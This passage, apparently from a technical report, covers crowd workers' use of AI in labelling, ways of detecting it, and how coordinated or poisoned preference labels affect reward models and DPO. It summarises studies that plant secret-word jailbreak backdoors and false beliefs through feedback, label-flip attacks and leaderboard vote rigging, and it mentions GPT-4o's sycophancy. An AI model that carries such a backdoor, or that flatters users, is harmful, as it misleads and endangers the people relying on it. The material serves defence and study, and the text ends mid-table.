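Later studies used surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text into every written answer.

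Two studies from 2026 looked for *AI agents*, programs that can complete a whole survey by themselves. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded one, which checked about 5,200 responses with Prolific's own detection tool. The other, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), used five tests first tried on 211 people in person.

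| Study | Sign of AI use | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Admission or suspicious pasting | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Prolific-funded study | Flag from Prolific's tool | About 16% | Under 1% (12 companies combined) |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

Of the people tested in person, 2.4% also failed at least one test. The difference from Prolific's 6% could be due to chance, so Prolific may have had hardly any agents.

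Mechanical Turk did far worse in every comparison, but its three figures measure different things. Xu and Malkin's survey counts a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, while a tool that looks for agents may miss that person. Some flagged accounts may not have used a language model. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific-funded study, told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests older kinds of scripts. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check these results because Prolific hasn't released its tool. Sybil attacks may also have inflated the 84%, since 41% of Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

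A study that defines suspicious behaviour broadly can find a high rate of it in almost any group of workers. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, report that 45% of people in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with a written question. People also copy text to look up a word or save their own draft, so 45% is closer to an upper limit on language model use than an estimate of it.

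All these figures come from surveys and short writing tasks, which makes them a poor guide to specialist work at Scale AI or Mercor.

### Text detectors and comparison with model answers

General-purpose text detectors are easy to use but unreliable. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave GPTZero ten summaries written by ChatGPT, it identified six. Their own classifier was 97% accurate on abstracts left out of its training data. But to train such a classifier, a requester needs human answers to the same task from before chatbots were common, and has to guess which model the workers use.

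In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing some written by a language model. Only five of the 44 had used a detector. Most relied on writing style, and 14 noticed that several workers' answers were very similar.

A requester can look for that similarity by asking popular chatbots the same question and comparing their answers with the workers'. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people flagged for pasting or for admitting AI use, 16 named a scientist or technologist, including six who named Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of the flagged group answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

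The contrast probably overstates how well the method works. By the paper's percentages, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 from Prolific, so part of the difference may be between the two workforces. A person may also answer that a ball is a sphere without using a language model. Such answers are more useful for choosing which accounts to examine than for deciding who cheated.

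### Blocked pasting and typing records

Requesters can also try to prevent the use of models. Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the summary task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of summaries were model-written. Asking workers directly not to use a model reduced this to 24.0%, and blocking copy and paste reduced it to 24.1%. Doing both reduced it to 15.8%. With the direct request, however, the summaries that the classifier rated as human retained fewer of the abstracts' important keywords.

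Stopping workers from pasting text also removes one of the best signs that they used a model. When Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used a model. They also found that 29% gave useless replies, such as answering "yes" to a question that required an explanation. The typing record was missing for 14%, perhaps because they had disabled the code that collected it.

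When a task requires typing, records of how workers type are among the better detection methods, though they are already a subject of the privacy dispute over Outlier. In Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests, a check for pasting and for unusually fast or regular typing caught every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions and flagged none of the 211 people tested in person. Another effective test hid an instruction in transparent text, which agents read but sighted people don't see. A screen reader might read that text to a blind worker, so failing this test alone shouldn't count as proof that a worker used a language model.

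Prolific says its check for AI-written answers, which examines more than 15 kinds of behaviour, has a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The precision depends on the share of AI-written answers in the test. If half the answers were AI-written, these figures imply that the check caught only about 46% of them. With that detection rate, the check would be right about 87% of the times it flagged someone in a pool where 8% of workers use AI.

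A determined opponent can beat typing checks. One expert who knew all of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never detected. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it on such surveys would lose money. But on a labelling job that pays $35 an hour, 22.5 minutes of work would earn about $13, which is more than the agent cost to run.

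### Human reviewers on OpenAI projects

People can recognise some model-written text. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters agreed fairly well about which participants had used a model, and 80% of those they suspected had also been flagged for pasting text or admitting to using a model. But the raters did not suspect 11 other flagged participants, and six of the people they did suspect had not been flagged.

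Reviewers check for AI use on OpenAI projects, where contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) quotes an internal document for these reviewers, who are also contractors. It forbids GPTZero and all other AI detectors because "They are not reliable." Reviewers should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not tell workers the reasons for their suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. But this means a wrongly accused worker has nothing specific to rebut.

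Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Speed is a doubtful sign, because the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than everyone else, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although that difference could be due to chance.

Two contractors told Cox that companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts are convincing evidence that people used AI on these projects and lost work over it. They don't show how common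 either was, because nobody supplied a count of dismissals or of the people who went unnoticed.

### Multiple-choice labels

A label such as "toxic" has no writing style, and choosing it involves no typing. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use *peer prediction*, which scores workers by how their answers relate to other workers' answers, without an answer key. Ordinary agreement would reward everyone who used the same model. Their method therefore measures whether two workers still agree more than chance once the model's answer is taken into account:

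1. Have a language model answer the questions, and sort them into piles according to its answers.
2. Take a question that the worker answered, and pick another worker who answered it too. Add a point if their answers match.
3. Pick a question from the same pile that the second worker answered. Subtract a point if that answer matches the first worker's answer from step 2.
4. Repeat, average the results for each pile, and weight each pile by its share of all questions.

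If k stands for the model's answer, the expected score is:

score = Σ P(k) × [P(match on the same question | k) − P(match on different questions | k)]

The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit. Someone who answers "not toxic" every time matches other people just as often on different questions as on the same one. When there are more than two options, the method can also count two different labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

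Suppose half of all comments are toxic, honest workers are right 90% of the time, and the model is right 70% of the time. Two honest workers give the same answer to the same comment 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Among comments that the model labels toxic, each honest worker answers "toxic" 66% of the time, so their answers to two different comments match 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). The match rate is the same among comments that the model labels non-toxic, so the score is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27.

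| Pair of workers | Match on the same comment | Match on different comments in a pile | Score | Score without the piles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 82% | 55% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| One honest, one using the model | 66% | 66% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both using the model | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Without the piles, the two people who used the model would get the highest score.

### What the score assumes

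The zeros in the table assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose that, for a tenth of the comments in a pile, each new run of the model is a coin toss. Two workers who use the model then match 95% of the time when they label the same comment and 90.5% of the time when they label different comments from the pile, for a score of 0.045.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that, under a strict condition, no cheating strategy can beat honest work by more than a small margin. The condition is that the answers the requester gets from a language model account for nearly everything that the workers' language-model answers have in common with one another and with the truth. The researchers tested this condition with five language models, and it generally failed, because even separate runs of the same model had more in common than the requester's answers accounted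 for.

A weaker condition is enough if workers answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. After accounting for the requester's model answers, two honest workers' answers must still have more in common than a model user's answers have with those of an honest worker or another model user. The condition held in the tests when the requester and the workers used the same model. A requester who doesn't know which model the workers use can calculate the score with several models and keep each worker's lowest result. The weaker condition doesn't cover someone who works out an honest answer and then combines it with the model's, but that person saves no effort.

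### How well it detected simulated cheats

Zhang, Pang and colleagues added simulated cheaters to real datasets. Some submitted GPT-4's answers, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen original worker would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater. This measure is called the AUC, and it would be 0.5 if scores were assigned at random.

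On 10,461 preference comparisons, the new score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the Dawid–Skene model and 0.70 for the same kind of score without the language model's answers. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures, the Dawid–Skene model's AUC was 0.41 or less, so it tended to rate the cheats above the honest workers. The new score's AUC was 0.77 or less in its worst tenth. Its advantage was smaller when workers judged whether comments were toxic, with an average AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.85 for the Dawid–Skene model.

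Having the language model's answers to half the questions was enough to beat the version without them in nearly every case. The Dawid–Skene model remains a good choice when only a few workers use language models or each uses a different one, because their answers then stand out from the majority.

These results treat every original worker as honest, although some may have cheated. Some of those workers scored below the average cheat, so a low score is weak grounds for an accusation. Detection also gets harder as models improve. If the model in the toxic-comment example were right 95% of the time, two honest workers would score only 0.06, barely above the 0.045 for two people using a slightly inconsistent model.

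### When model assistance is allowed

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating, because whether it is cheating depends on what the requester asked for. In their study, the summaries that the classifier rated as model-written retained 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for those it rated as human. A requester who only wants informative summaries might welcome that, although the summaries rated as model-written were also much more alike. But if the task is to find out which reply people prefer, even a well-argued answer from a model is of no use to the requester.

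Some requesters themselves show workers a model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 annotators recruited through Prolific. Five people labelled each conversation excerpt, either alone or after seeing a model's labels. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked alone, and between 81% and 87% when they could see its suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance.

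Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because they also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. With suggestions, they felt more confident and failed basic comprehension questions about as often as without them.

The experiment shows that GPT-4's suggestions could change a study's conclusions. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw the suggestions found 19. The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because excerpts about community life have no answer key. But the assisted labels can't be used to evaluate GPT-4, because they raised its measured F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79 without any change in the model. A requester who allows suggestions can hide them from a random group of workers, as Schroeder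 and colleagues did, and compare that group's labels with everyone else's to measure the suggestions' effect.

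## What coordinated labels do to reward models and the models trained on them

To turn preference comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired contests. It gives every reply a score r and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects how often people prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

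Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. Solving the formula for the score gap gives r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of votes for A.

Suppose honest raters prefer reply A to the other reply 80% of the time, so the reward gap between the two is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Now suppose a fifth of the votes don't come from honest raters.

| The other fifth of the votes | A's share of all votes | Score gap |
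|---|---|---|
| Also honest | 80% | 1.39 |
| Random | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% | 1.05 |
| Always for B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.58 |
| Always for A | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 84% | 1.66 |

Random votes reduce A's average lead but don't eliminate it as long as some honest votes remain. Votes that always go to B put B ahead once they exceed 37.5% of the total.

Copying also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. With n independent votes, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). If A wins 80 of 100 votes, the standard error is 0.25, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.90 to 1.88, equivalent to a preference rate between 71% and 87%. But if 20 people each voted through five accounts, only 20 of the votes are independent. The standard error is then 0.56, and the 95% interval for the preference rate runs from 57% to 92%. A requester who doesn't know about the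 copying will calculate the narrower interval.

The interval can also exclude the true gap. When a fifth of 100 votes always go to B, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.98, well below the gap of 1.39 under honest voting. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

A reward model usually gets only a few votes on each of many thousands of pairs of replies. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log P(the chosen reply wins) over all the votes. Each copied vote adds another term to that sum, as if another person had agreed. The network also has to generalise to replies that nobody compared, so the damage depends on what the wrong votes have in common.

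### Noise, one person's taste, and planted behaviour

Reward models tolerate a good deal of *random noise*, meaning wrong votes that are unrelated to one another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When 25% of the training labels were deliberately corrupted at random, performance stayed close to the uncorrupted baseline on two benchmarks. It held up best on safety and suffered more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

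Colluding raters can also skew a reward model without anyone giving a false answer. If one conscientious rater likes long replies with bullet points, and 19 other accounts copy that rater, the reward model is trained on one person's taste as if 20 people shared it. Workers who paste their comparisons into the same chatbot would similarly pass on its preferences. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, compares an AI annotator's preferences with people's and finds that the differences are systematic, not random.

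In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from data collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. The majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Nothing suggests that these annotators were colluding, and some verdicts probably flipped just because fewer votes remained. But the researchers found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so adding more annotators of the same kind would not have averaged it out.

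The third harm is a *planted behaviour*, which appears only when the input contains something specific, such as a secret word or a certain topic. The wrong votes occur only on those inputs, so the model behaves normally on everything else and can pass ordinary tests.

### Backdoors planted through preference labels

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who wanted a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever the user added a secret word. They altered part of a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two replies. The simulated annotator controlled both the prompts and the labels, as a real one working on that dataset would have.

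Changing 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion parameters from 73% to 43% when the secret word was present, so the model scored the harmful reply higher more often than not. With 5% changed, accuracy fell to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary conversations stayed at about 74%. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was just as vulnerable.

Corrupting the finished chatbot took about ten times as much data as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared when Rando and Tramèr changed 5% of the conversations, or about 2,100. Changing 3% was enough if they trained for twice as long or limited the attack to one topic, murder. They thought 5% might be impractical in real life. In the last stage of training, the reward model replaces the annotators, so the attacker can no longer label anything.

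The test assumed that nobody checked the labels and that developers reused the attacker's prompts in the last stage. Nvidia's pipeline would be harder to attack, because its annotators don't write the prompts and at least three of them judge each comparison. To control 5% of its 40,000 comparisons by casting three votes on each, a group would need to submit 6,000 answers, the combined output of 200 to 300 average annotators. The platform would also have to assign the group's members to the same comparisons.

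Many developers now skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the chatbot itself on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a different score:

score of a reply = β × log(its probability under the new model / its probability under the original model)

DPO training raises the score of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the new model can drift from the original. According to *SAFER* (2025), a paper on cleaning preference data, Pathmanathan and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing as little as 0.5% of the data could plant a backdoor through DPO. Rando and Tramèr needed ten times that share to backdoor a finished chatbot. A plausible reason is that DPO has no separate last stage to weaken the attack, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

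### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbot companies also learn from users' thumbs-up clicks, so an attacker may not need to be hired as a labeler to influence a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) presents a system that trains on such reactions from users of a live product, and acknowledges that the feedback is occasionally adversarial.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm such feedback could do. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts and rated the replies, but the model wrote every reply. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the result. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted after training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

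| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 51–65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. The multiple-choice results for the false claims exaggerate the danger, because people usually ask a chatbot open questions. Even when half of the 10,000 examples came from the attacker, the model gave the attacker's answer to only 16% of open questions. The coding result is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it knows.

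They also repeated the invented-animal test with DPO. They call the effects comparable, but the planted claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, a much weaker effect than the main result.

Diluting the attack didn't weaken it much. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, and Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr's results suggested that the share matters more. The two findings may be compatible, because ordinary feedback seldom mentions a particular invented headline, so it does little to correct it, whereas every honest vote in Rando and Tramèr's dataset trained the model to avoid harm.

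### Attackers who control only the labels

On many labelling jobs, workers can't write the prompts or influence the replies, so they can attack only by choosing the wrong reply. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses how few labels such a worker could flip to steer a reward model to a chosen target. It shows that an attacker can often get the same reward model with fewer flips than an earlier attack used, so the shares of flipped labels in older experiments are not a reliable minimum for a successful attack.

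*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) does a similar analysis for DPO. In a simplified version of DPO, flipping a label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount:

1. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected replies, and σ the model's current probability for the recorded preference.
2. With the original label, the comparison contributes β(σ − 1)v to the gradient, the quantity that tells training which way to adjust the model.
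3. With the label flipped, it contributes βσv.
4. The difference is βv, which doesn't depend on σ and so is the same at every stage of training.

Anyone who can see the data can therefore work out beforehand which label flips would matter most. This helps attackers, but it also helps defenders see which comparisons to worry about.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared random label flips with flips chosen to push a model towards an opposite target. In each case they flipped 48,000 (30%) of 160,000 preferences derived from Reddit, then measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on the original labels, with 0 meaning no difference. The distance was 0.041 for random flips and 0.289 for chosen flips, about seven times as large.

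This is good evidence that coordinated errors do more harm than scattered ones, but we can infer little from it about how likely such an attack is. Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, and the attacker could pick from the whole dataset, which no crowd worker sees. Their models were also tiny, with 384 adjustable parameters.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Several training methods are meant to cope with wrong preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one of them, robust DPO, which assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being flipped. If L(A, B) is the normal training loss when A is the preferred reply, the corrected loss is:

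[(1 − ε) × L(A, B) − ε × L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

The formula subtracts what the flipped labels would contribute on average. At ε = 0.5 it divides by zero, because the labels then contain no information. The guide suggests ε values between 0.05 and 0.2 for real annotation.

For a single pair with many votes, the correction amounts to replacing A's observed share of the votes, q, with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). A random vote is the same as an honest vote with a 50% chance of being flipped, so if a fifth of the votes are random, ε is 0.1. Here is what that setting does when honest raters prefer A 80% of the time:

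| Dishonest votes | A's observed share | A's share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth, at random | 74% | 80% |
| A fifth, all for B | 64% | 67.5% |
| Three-fifths, all for B | 32% | 27.5% |

When the errors are random, the correction restores the truth exactly. It helps only a little when a small group votes together. If one person controls three of the five accounts on an item, the correction makes things worse, because it strengthens whichever side already has more votes.

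Yang and colleagues' experiment shows the same reversal. The table gives the distance from the model trained on the original labels, so lower is better. In "largest flips", the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest βv, and in "targeted flips", the attacker pushed the model towards a chosen target.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Largest flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
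| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers supplied the true flip rate. Dr. DPO gives less weight to comparisons that are hard for the model to fit. If the coordinated labels are easy to fit, it discounts the honest ones, much as the Dawid–Skene model comes to give more weight to copied labels.

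Yang and colleagues' own defence, trimming, removes the comparisons with the largest βv before training, without trying to identify which ones an attacker changed. This worked very well when the attacker had flipped exactly those comparisons. Only 42% of the targeted attack's flips were in the removed set, and trimming then did worse than plain DPO. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model fixed most of this problem but made results somewhat worse when the labels were clean. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the population of raters, was hardly affected by any attack, but its results never came close to the clean model's.

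Larger models show some of the same pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on preference labels, some of which they had flipped either at random or to favour shorter replies. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels to favour shorter replies, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. Their own method, GAPO, got worse gradually and remained the best. At each step, GAPO nudges the model in the direction that most weakens its current preferences, and gives less weight to comparisons whose result changes a lot. They didn't test it against an attacker who chose flips to defeat it.

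The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also helps less when errors have a pattern. In simulations, it reduced relative error by 0.25 compared with plain DPO when labels were flipped at random, but by 0.14 when the flips depended on features of the replies. The researchers tuned every method on clean data, which a requester with unreliable workers may not have. In one of the image-model tests in *DeDPO*, where the labels came from an AI annotator, plain DPO beat all three noise-tolerant methods.

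Workers who always click the left-hand reply make errors in a consistent direction, but this common pattern doesn't harm these methods if the replies are shuffled before they are shown. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that errors which depend only on position are equivalent to random flips if the better reply is equally likely to be on either side, which shuffling ensures. Shuffling doesn't help against workers who recognise what they are voting for.

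The methods in Yang et al. and Cho et al. use only the comparisons, not the identities of the people who made them. They therefore cannot distinguish five copied votes from five independent ones at any setting of ε.

### Fake votes on model-comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks AI models by applying the Bradley–Terry model to votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and picks one. Anyone can vote, and companies have a motive to cheat because a high rank is good publicity.

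Moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer votes. Rising four places took 381 votes for the lowest-ranked model in the study and 3,127 for the fifth-placed model. Because the site picks the models more or less at random, an attacker would have to view many more comparisons than that, which gives the site's operators a chance to notice.

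Votes can raise a model's rank even in comparisons that don't include it. If model A is just behind model B, votes for a weak model over B can lower B's score enough to put A ahead. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. A few hundred extra votes improved a model's rank, far fewer than were needed when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it. The defences tested were not enough to stop this.

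In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes for 55 models, adding up to 10,000 votes or prompts and up to ten models.

| Manipulation | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Strategic votes | 20 places |
| Honest votes on prompts chosen to suit the model | 15 places |
| Entering copies of another model that the favoured model usually beats | 15 places |
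| Chosen prompts and copied models together | 45 places |

Manipulation may be hardest to catch when people vote honestly but choose prompts that favor a particular model, because each vote reflects a real preference. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added prompts were in Hungarian, which it handled well. The site could notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by whether they called for creativity or mathematics worked nearly as well.

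Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes moved a model up two or three places. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on the leaderboard, so the same rise might take about 100,000 votes on LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million. This estimate is rough because rank also depends on how close the models' scores are. A model just below several others with similar scores can pass them with a small gain.

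Strategic voters also have to work out which anonymous models they are looking at. Fleisig and colleagues identified openly available models with a precision of more than 80%, and others about 40% to 50% of the time. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any of this on the live site, so nobody knows how many votes the site's bot detection would have caught.

They propose several defences:

- Require voters to log in and verify who they are, and look for people whose votes always help the same model.
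- Stop visitors from looking at many comparisons and voting on only a few.
- Group similar prompts and give each group equal weight, so that extra prompts in one language count for less.
- Limit how many similar models a company can enter at once.
- Give more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest rise from copied models from 15 places to 8, although the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

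Verification would make a Sybil attack more expensive but wouldn't stop a group of real people from coordinating. Fleisig and colleagues admit that strategic voting remains hard to detect when a group shares the work or each member cheats only some of the time.

Paid labellers can have a similar motive. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labellers who misreport their preferences to bring the finished model closer to their own views. A labeller who mildly prefers one reply might vote as if the other were terrible. The paper proposes training methods meant to remove the benefit of exaggerating. However, it considers labellers who act individually, and a group that coordinates its votes is harder to guard against.

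### A contractor who says they chose the worst answers

An anonymous contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose outputs at random or purposely picked the worst one to try to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

The account is reasonable evidence that some workers want to harm a model and not just save effort. It leaves out which models were involved, how many labels the contractor submitted and whether reviewers removed them, and Cox doesn't report any test of the effect. The contractor doesn't mention working with anyone else.

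If they acted alone, their doubts are probably justified. One rater in 300 who always picks the worse reply would lower the score gap in the opening example from 1.39 to 1.37. If 20 accounts out of 100 did the same, the gap would fall to 0.58. A lone saboteur could do more damage on a specialised project where only one person rates each item.

### Whether collusion has harmed a deployed model

Neither the poisoning experiments nor the press investigations of Scale AI, Mercor and OpenAI's contractors identify a deployed model that worker collusion has harmed. In the experiments, researchers changed the data themselves and trained models much smaller than today's leading ones. The reports of spam in Scale AI's work for Google describe what workers submitted, not how Gemini behaved afterwards.

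This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Rando and Tramèr's corrupted reward models scored normally on ordinary tests, and a group's taste would be even harder to spot because nobody knows how the model would have scored answers without it. To prove harm, a developer would have to find the suspect labels, retrain without them and compare the two models. Only the developer has the data to do that, and it has little reason to publish the result.

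Feedback can distort a deployed model even when no one coordinates it. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 disclosure about sycophancy in GPT-4o, then one of its main ChatGPT models, as an example of the risks of learning from users. A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them too readily, and thousands of users could produce one by each honestly rewarding flattering replies.

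## Deciding what to do with flagged workers and their labels

A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs. If a test wrongly flags one honest pair in a thousand, it will flag about 500 pairs even when nobody is colluding. Each worker belongs to 999 pairs, so if the errors are unrelated, about 63% of honest workers will appear in at least one flagged pair. A requester who banned everyone in a flagged pair would lose most of the workforce.

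### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations* (2015) applies it to every pair of exam candidates. With 1,000 workers and a 5% limit, a requester may flag a pair only if the chance of two honest workers agreeing that closely is less than one in ten million.

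This protects honest workers but misses many copiers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong:

1. For every pair, calculate the p-value, which is the chance that honest workers would agree at least this much.
2. Rank the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the last pair whose p-value is at most 5% × (its rank / the number of pairs).
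4. Flag that pair and every pair above it.

The limit for the first pair is the same as under Bonferroni, but the limit for the hundredth is 100 times looser. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) favours this kind of procedure when there are many people to judge, even though it produces more false positives.

Suppose every pair of workers shares 100 two-choice questions, everyone is right 70% of the time, and 100 of the 499,500 pairs copy on half their questions. Honest pairs agree on 58 questions on average, and copying pairs on 79.

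| Rule | Agreements needed | Copying pairs caught | Honest pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand, uncorrected | 74 | 91 | About 320 | 22% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 80 | 46 | 1 or 2 | 97% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 83 | 20 | Almost certainly none | Over 99% |

Most of the uncorrected test's flags are wrong, even though the test is good by ordinary standards, because honest pairs outnumber copying pairs by 5,000 to 1. Raising the number of shared questions to 200 per pair would let even the Bonferroni rule catch about 87 of the 100 copying pairs.

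All three rules depend on accurate p-values. Romero and colleagues checked theirs on 100,000 pairs of Colombian candidates who sat the exam in different rooms and so couldn't have copied. The indices should have flagged one pair per 1,000, but they flagged between 0.2 and 2.6 per 1,000, depending on the index and the exam. The researchers also warn that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes honest pairs are independent. Pairs of labellers often aren't independent, because one person with unusual habits may resemble dozens of others.

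A permutation test relies less on formulas. It shuffles the data many times to see how strong a pattern arises without collusion. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* used such tests on groups of reviewers and kept false positives below 1% on data from a machine-learning conference. Across 499,500 pairs, a 1% rate would still mean about 5,000 false flags.

Testing individuals requires far fewer tests. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for annotators who favour one side of the screen when comparing two items. Their method gives each annotator an artificial counterpart with no real bias, and uses the number of counterparts it flags to estimate how many annotators it has flagged wrongly. In simulations with 50 biased annotators among 150, it found 48 to 50 of them on average, and about 10% to 13% of its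 flags were wrong, close to the target of 10%.

On real comparisons of people's ages, one flagged annotator clicked left all 63 times. Another clicked left 32 times and right 48 times. An unbiased person would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so treating the two annotators alike would be harsh on the second. Xu and colleagues keep both people's labels, estimate each person's bias and correct for it.

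### What each response does to the labels

Suppose a requester flags three of the five accounts that labelled a question with two possible answers. Every independent worker is right 70% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows how often the final label is right.

| Response | The flag was wrong | Three copies of one ordinary worker | Three accounts that always lie |
|---|---|---|---|
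| Leave the labels alone | 84% | 70% | 0% |
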